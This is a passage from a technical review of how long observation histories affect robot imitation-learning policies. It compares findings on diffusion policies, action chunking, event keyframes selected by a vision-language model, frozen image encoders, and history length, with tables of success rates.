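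When the long-history policies returned the block to one of its two possible starting places, it was usually the right one. With little data, their main difficulty was the pushing itself. Miscounting, forgetting and simply not using the past are therefore poor explanations for these failures.

In the peg task with 50 demonstrations, longer histories lowered the loss on both training and held-out recordings but also lowered the success rate. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting and distribution shift. Copying could produce the same pattern, but they did not measure copying. They note that nobody has established how much causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

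Agarwal and colleagues also questioned which part of Torne and colleagues' method made it succeed. Past-action prediction was already in Chi and colleagues' code, and Agarwal and colleagues used it in their own plain long-history policies, some of which still failed. Past-action prediction alone gave no consistent benefit. Freezing the image encoder, which Torne and colleagues had presented only as a way to save memory, contributed to the improvement in most tasks. Choosing among several candidate sequences made almost no difference. On one task, policies succeeded in 176 of 200 trials with it and 175 without it, and on another, in 190 with it and 188 without it.

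A weakness of these comparisons is that Agarwal and colleagues trained each policy only once and, in simulation, reported the best of several saved versions. Choosing the best version raises every method's reported score, but it could raise scores more for methods with less stable training.

Their own remedy trains one policy on histories of many lengths. With few demonstrations, training starts with short histories and gradually adds longer ones, so the policy first learns to manipulate objects without a long history to overfit to. On the smallest datasets, this raised success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 over the best plain long-history policy. Like past-motion dropout in driving, the method withholds part of the history during training, but it always keeps the most recent observations.

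### Losing track of progress

In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues looked inside history policies to see what they had learned. A simulated robot had to enter the password 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions changed between trials. In this password, a 1 can be followed by another 1, a 2 or a 3, so the robot has to keep track of how many buttons it has pressed.

Mark and colleagues trained a classifier to read that number from the policy's internal features. It worked well on expert recordings, whether the policy had learned to predict chunks of 10 or 50 actions. On the policy's own runs, the classifier's error was 7.2 times as high with 10-action chunks and 2.9 times as high with 50-action chunks. With the shorter chunks, its accuracy was close to chance.

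Performance changed in the same way. Shorter chunks greatly reduced the history policy's score but barely affected a similar policy that received the true number of presses. A policy trained to predict 50 actions but carry out only 10 at a time did much better than one trained to predict 10. Predicting more actions must therefore have changed what the policy learned, apart from any benefit of using its history less often.

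This is the most direct evidence that predicting chunks makes histories less misleading. It does not show that the original fault was copying, since the policy could have tracked its progress wrongly in other ways. For example, if nearly every downward movement in the demonstrations ended in a button press, a network could count movements instead of presses, which would fail as soon as the robot missed a button.

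### Too few histories in the demonstrations

Mark and colleagues next trained the image encoder to identify the true number of presses, the information the task requires. The encoder became more accurate on new expert recordings, but its accuracy on the policy's own runs fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Guessing among the seven possible numbers would give about 14 per cent. The share of digits that the robot entered correctly fell from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent.

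They attribute this to the small range of histories in the demonstrations. If each remembered frame could look ten different ways, five frames could form 100,000 histories, and ten frames could form 10 billion. Experts produce only a few of these because they seldom hesitate, miss a grasp or repeat a step. The extra training made the encoder better at recognising progress in expert histories, but it did so through cues that failed in the robot's own histories.

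The result shows that a policy can fail to track its progress correctly even when training specifies exactly what to track. But it comes from one way of adding the information in one task, so other changes to the training loss might still work. An expert who labelled the robot's own runs, as in DAgger, could supply the missing histories. Mark and colleagues instead changed the policy's input.

### Remembering a few events

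Big Picture Policies replaces the regular series of past frames with a few keyframes, which are images of important events. An engineer describes an event in words, such as the robot having just picked up a mug, and a vision-language model checks the camera images for it about once a second. Wen and colleagues (2021) instead gave more weight to steps where the expert's action was hard to predict.

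If φ(oₜ) is 1 when the model answers yes and 0 when it answers no, the keyframes are the steps

{t : φ(oₜ) = 1 and φ(oₜ₋₁) = 0}

The method keeps only the first image of each event as a keyframe, and the policy receives these keyframes and the current image. A robot that needs three attempts to grasp a mug therefore has the same event in its history as one that needs a single attempt, so the policy's input stays closer to the demonstrations. Because the model takes 3 to 5 seconds to produce an output, training omits any keyframe from the last 3 seconds.

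Mark and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real two-armed robot. All the policies used diffusion and predicted 50 actions at once. The figures are percentages.

| Task | Event keyframes | Past-action prediction | Plain history | Current frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for keys | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
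| Replace a mug | 60.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack | 56.0 | 52.0 | 21.0 | 6.5 |
| Average | 53.6 | 31.8 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

The stacking figures are the average share of the task completed, not the success rate. The keyframe and past-action policies each finished that task in 2 of 18 trials. On the other three tasks, the average success rate was 53 per cent with keyframes and 25 per cent with past-action prediction.

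With a plain history, the robot sometimes moved an empty gripper to the bowl and opened it, or tried to grasp again when it already held marshmallows. It seemed to continue a sequence from the demonstrations regardless of what had happened. This resembles copying the last action, but the robot reproduced a longer pattern.

Predicting past actions helped when those actions showed how far the task had progressed. To reconstruct the movements in the stacking task, for example, a policy has to keep track of which pieces it has moved. But a robot pulls its arm away from a drawer in much the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the keys, so a policy can reconstruct that movement without keeping track of which happened.

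Keyframes require someone to decide in advance which events matter, and the vision-language model can miss or misidentify those events. In the mug task, Mark and colleagues replaced the keyframes it selected with the first image of each trial, which shows where both mugs started. Success rose from 60 to 70 per cent, so errors in choosing keyframes explained only some of the failures. Other failures came from gaps in the demonstrations. For example, the robot sometimes dropped the keys inside a drawer, and no demonstration showed how to recover.

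### The dispute over frozen encoders

Mark and colleagues did not retest Torne and colleagues' complete method. They trained the image encoder on all the past frames instead of freezing it, because freezing it reduced the share of correct digits in the password task from 55.5 to 43.5 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues later found that freezing the encoder usually helped.

The encoders had learned from different inputs. Mark and colleagues froze an encoder from a single-frame policy, whose training did not require it to extract information that mattered only for memory. Torne and colleagues trained theirs with a short history and long predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues also started from short-history policies. Freezing an encoder prevents it from overfitting to a small set of long histories, but also from adapting to unfamiliar uses of past images. Which effect is larger may depend on the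 task and the amount of data.

The teams also report different results for plain histories. In the marshmallow task, Mark and colleagues' plain policy succeeded in 25 per cent of trials after 250 demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues reported high success on their own version of the task after only 100 demonstrations, using 92 past time steps. The teams used different robots and surroundings, and they defined a plain history differently. Agarwal and colleagues' policy also predicted its past actions, so its results are more comparable to the 35 per cent success that Mark and colleagues reported for past-action prediction. The type of network probably does not explain the difference, because all three types that Agarwal and colleagues tried did about equally well on this task.

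### When more demonstrations help

Mark and colleagues collected 900 demonstrations of the mug task from five operators with different habits and used 200 of them in the main comparison. When they added more, the policy with plain histories at first got worse, but with enough demonstrations it matched the success rate of the keyframe policy. This fits the coverage explanation, since more varied operators produce more varied histories.

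*Workspace Models* (2026) also reports that performance falls as tasks require longer memory, and concludes that training on a plain history takes too much data to be practical for robots.

However, more recordings do not always add the histories a robot needs. Park and Levine's experiment compared policies that chose one action at a time with policies that executed chunks, each with and without past states. Policies with a history sometimes did worse even with unlimited scripted demonstrations, so predicting a sequence did not always prevent the problem. A scripted expert can repeat a task millions of times without making the mistakes an imitator makes. The mug demonstrations came from people, who vary more.

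### Choosing the length of a history

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, tested history length on simulated kitchen tasks. At each decision, their policy compresses the images and robot readings into a single list of numbers. One network combines these lists over time, and a diffusion network produces the next chunk of several actions. The table shows averages over two training runs with 300 demonstrations for each of 23 tasks. The error is the root-mean-square error on held-out recordings.

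| Decisions in history, including the current one | Action error | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 0.138 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 0.132 | 48.3 |

Prediction error kept falling as the history grew, but the success rate was highest with a history of five decisions. It was slightly lower with ten, by 3.4 percentage points in one training run and 1.6 in the other. Even so, choosing the history length by prediction error would have led to the worse policy.

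Yang and colleagues also took policies trained with a history of ten decisions and shortened that history at test time. Success fell in all 50 policies when only one or two decisions remained, but changed little with five. In the setting shown in the table, a policy trained with ten decisions succeeded in 27.9 per cent of trials when it received just the current one, compared with 47.2 per cent for a policy trained and tested on the current observation alone.

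The policy had seen short inputs in training, which included every history length from one to ten. Training with a long history had made it rely on past observations even though the tasks could be done about as well without them. The experiment did not test whether the policy used these observations to copy past actions or for something useful, such as estimating how objects were moving.

Other tasks do need a long history. In one, a robot sorts three coloured blocks by swapping two at a time, in an order that the current image does not reveal. Yang and colleagues trained a policy with up to 608 past decisions, or about two and a half minutes, and then varied how much of this history it received. Success rose from 28 per cent with 32 decisions to 95 per cent with 608. In the 24 trials that needed one swap, the robot succeeded with every history length. In the 16 that needed five swaps, it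 succeeded in none with 64 decisions and in 15 with 608.

They then let the robot continue after it had sorted the blocks. The demonstrations contained at most five swaps, but in one trial the robot made 31 in the correct order over 14 minutes, long after the start of the trial had dropped out of its history. Five of the nine trials continued past that point. The swaps repeat in a cycle of three, which the policy had apparently learned. Continuing a past pattern was correct here, and the policy could do it with histories that no demonstration contained. In the earlier test, most failures began when the robot misplaced a block and then stalled without correcting it.

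In their study of proprioception, Zhao and colleagues gave policies up to 96 of the robot's own states but only current camera images. A short history of states helped, while a much longer one did harm. The benefit also depended on where the states entered the model. Replacing one state with eight raised success on the longer tasks from 28.2 to 39.0 per cent when the states went directly to the part that generates actions, but changed it from 34.4 to 33.8 per cent when they entered with the images and instructions.

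Zhao and colleagues measured how the states affected the predicted action by blanking them in recorded situations. On their scale, 1 means that the states moved the action directly towards the expert's, and 0 means that they had no tendency to do so. For states that went directly to the action generator, the average was 0.08 with one state and 0.27 with eight. Copying could also produce this improvement, because the expert had produced all the past states in these recordings. The higher success rate when the robot acted alone is better evidence that the short history was useful.

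When Zhao and colleagues described the robot's state by its joint angles, a history of eight states raised success from 31.4 to 36.2 per cent through the action generator and from 33.6 to 35.8 per cent through the other route. The two eight-state results are too close to show which route is better. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the benefit of a short history is more certain than the best place to add it.
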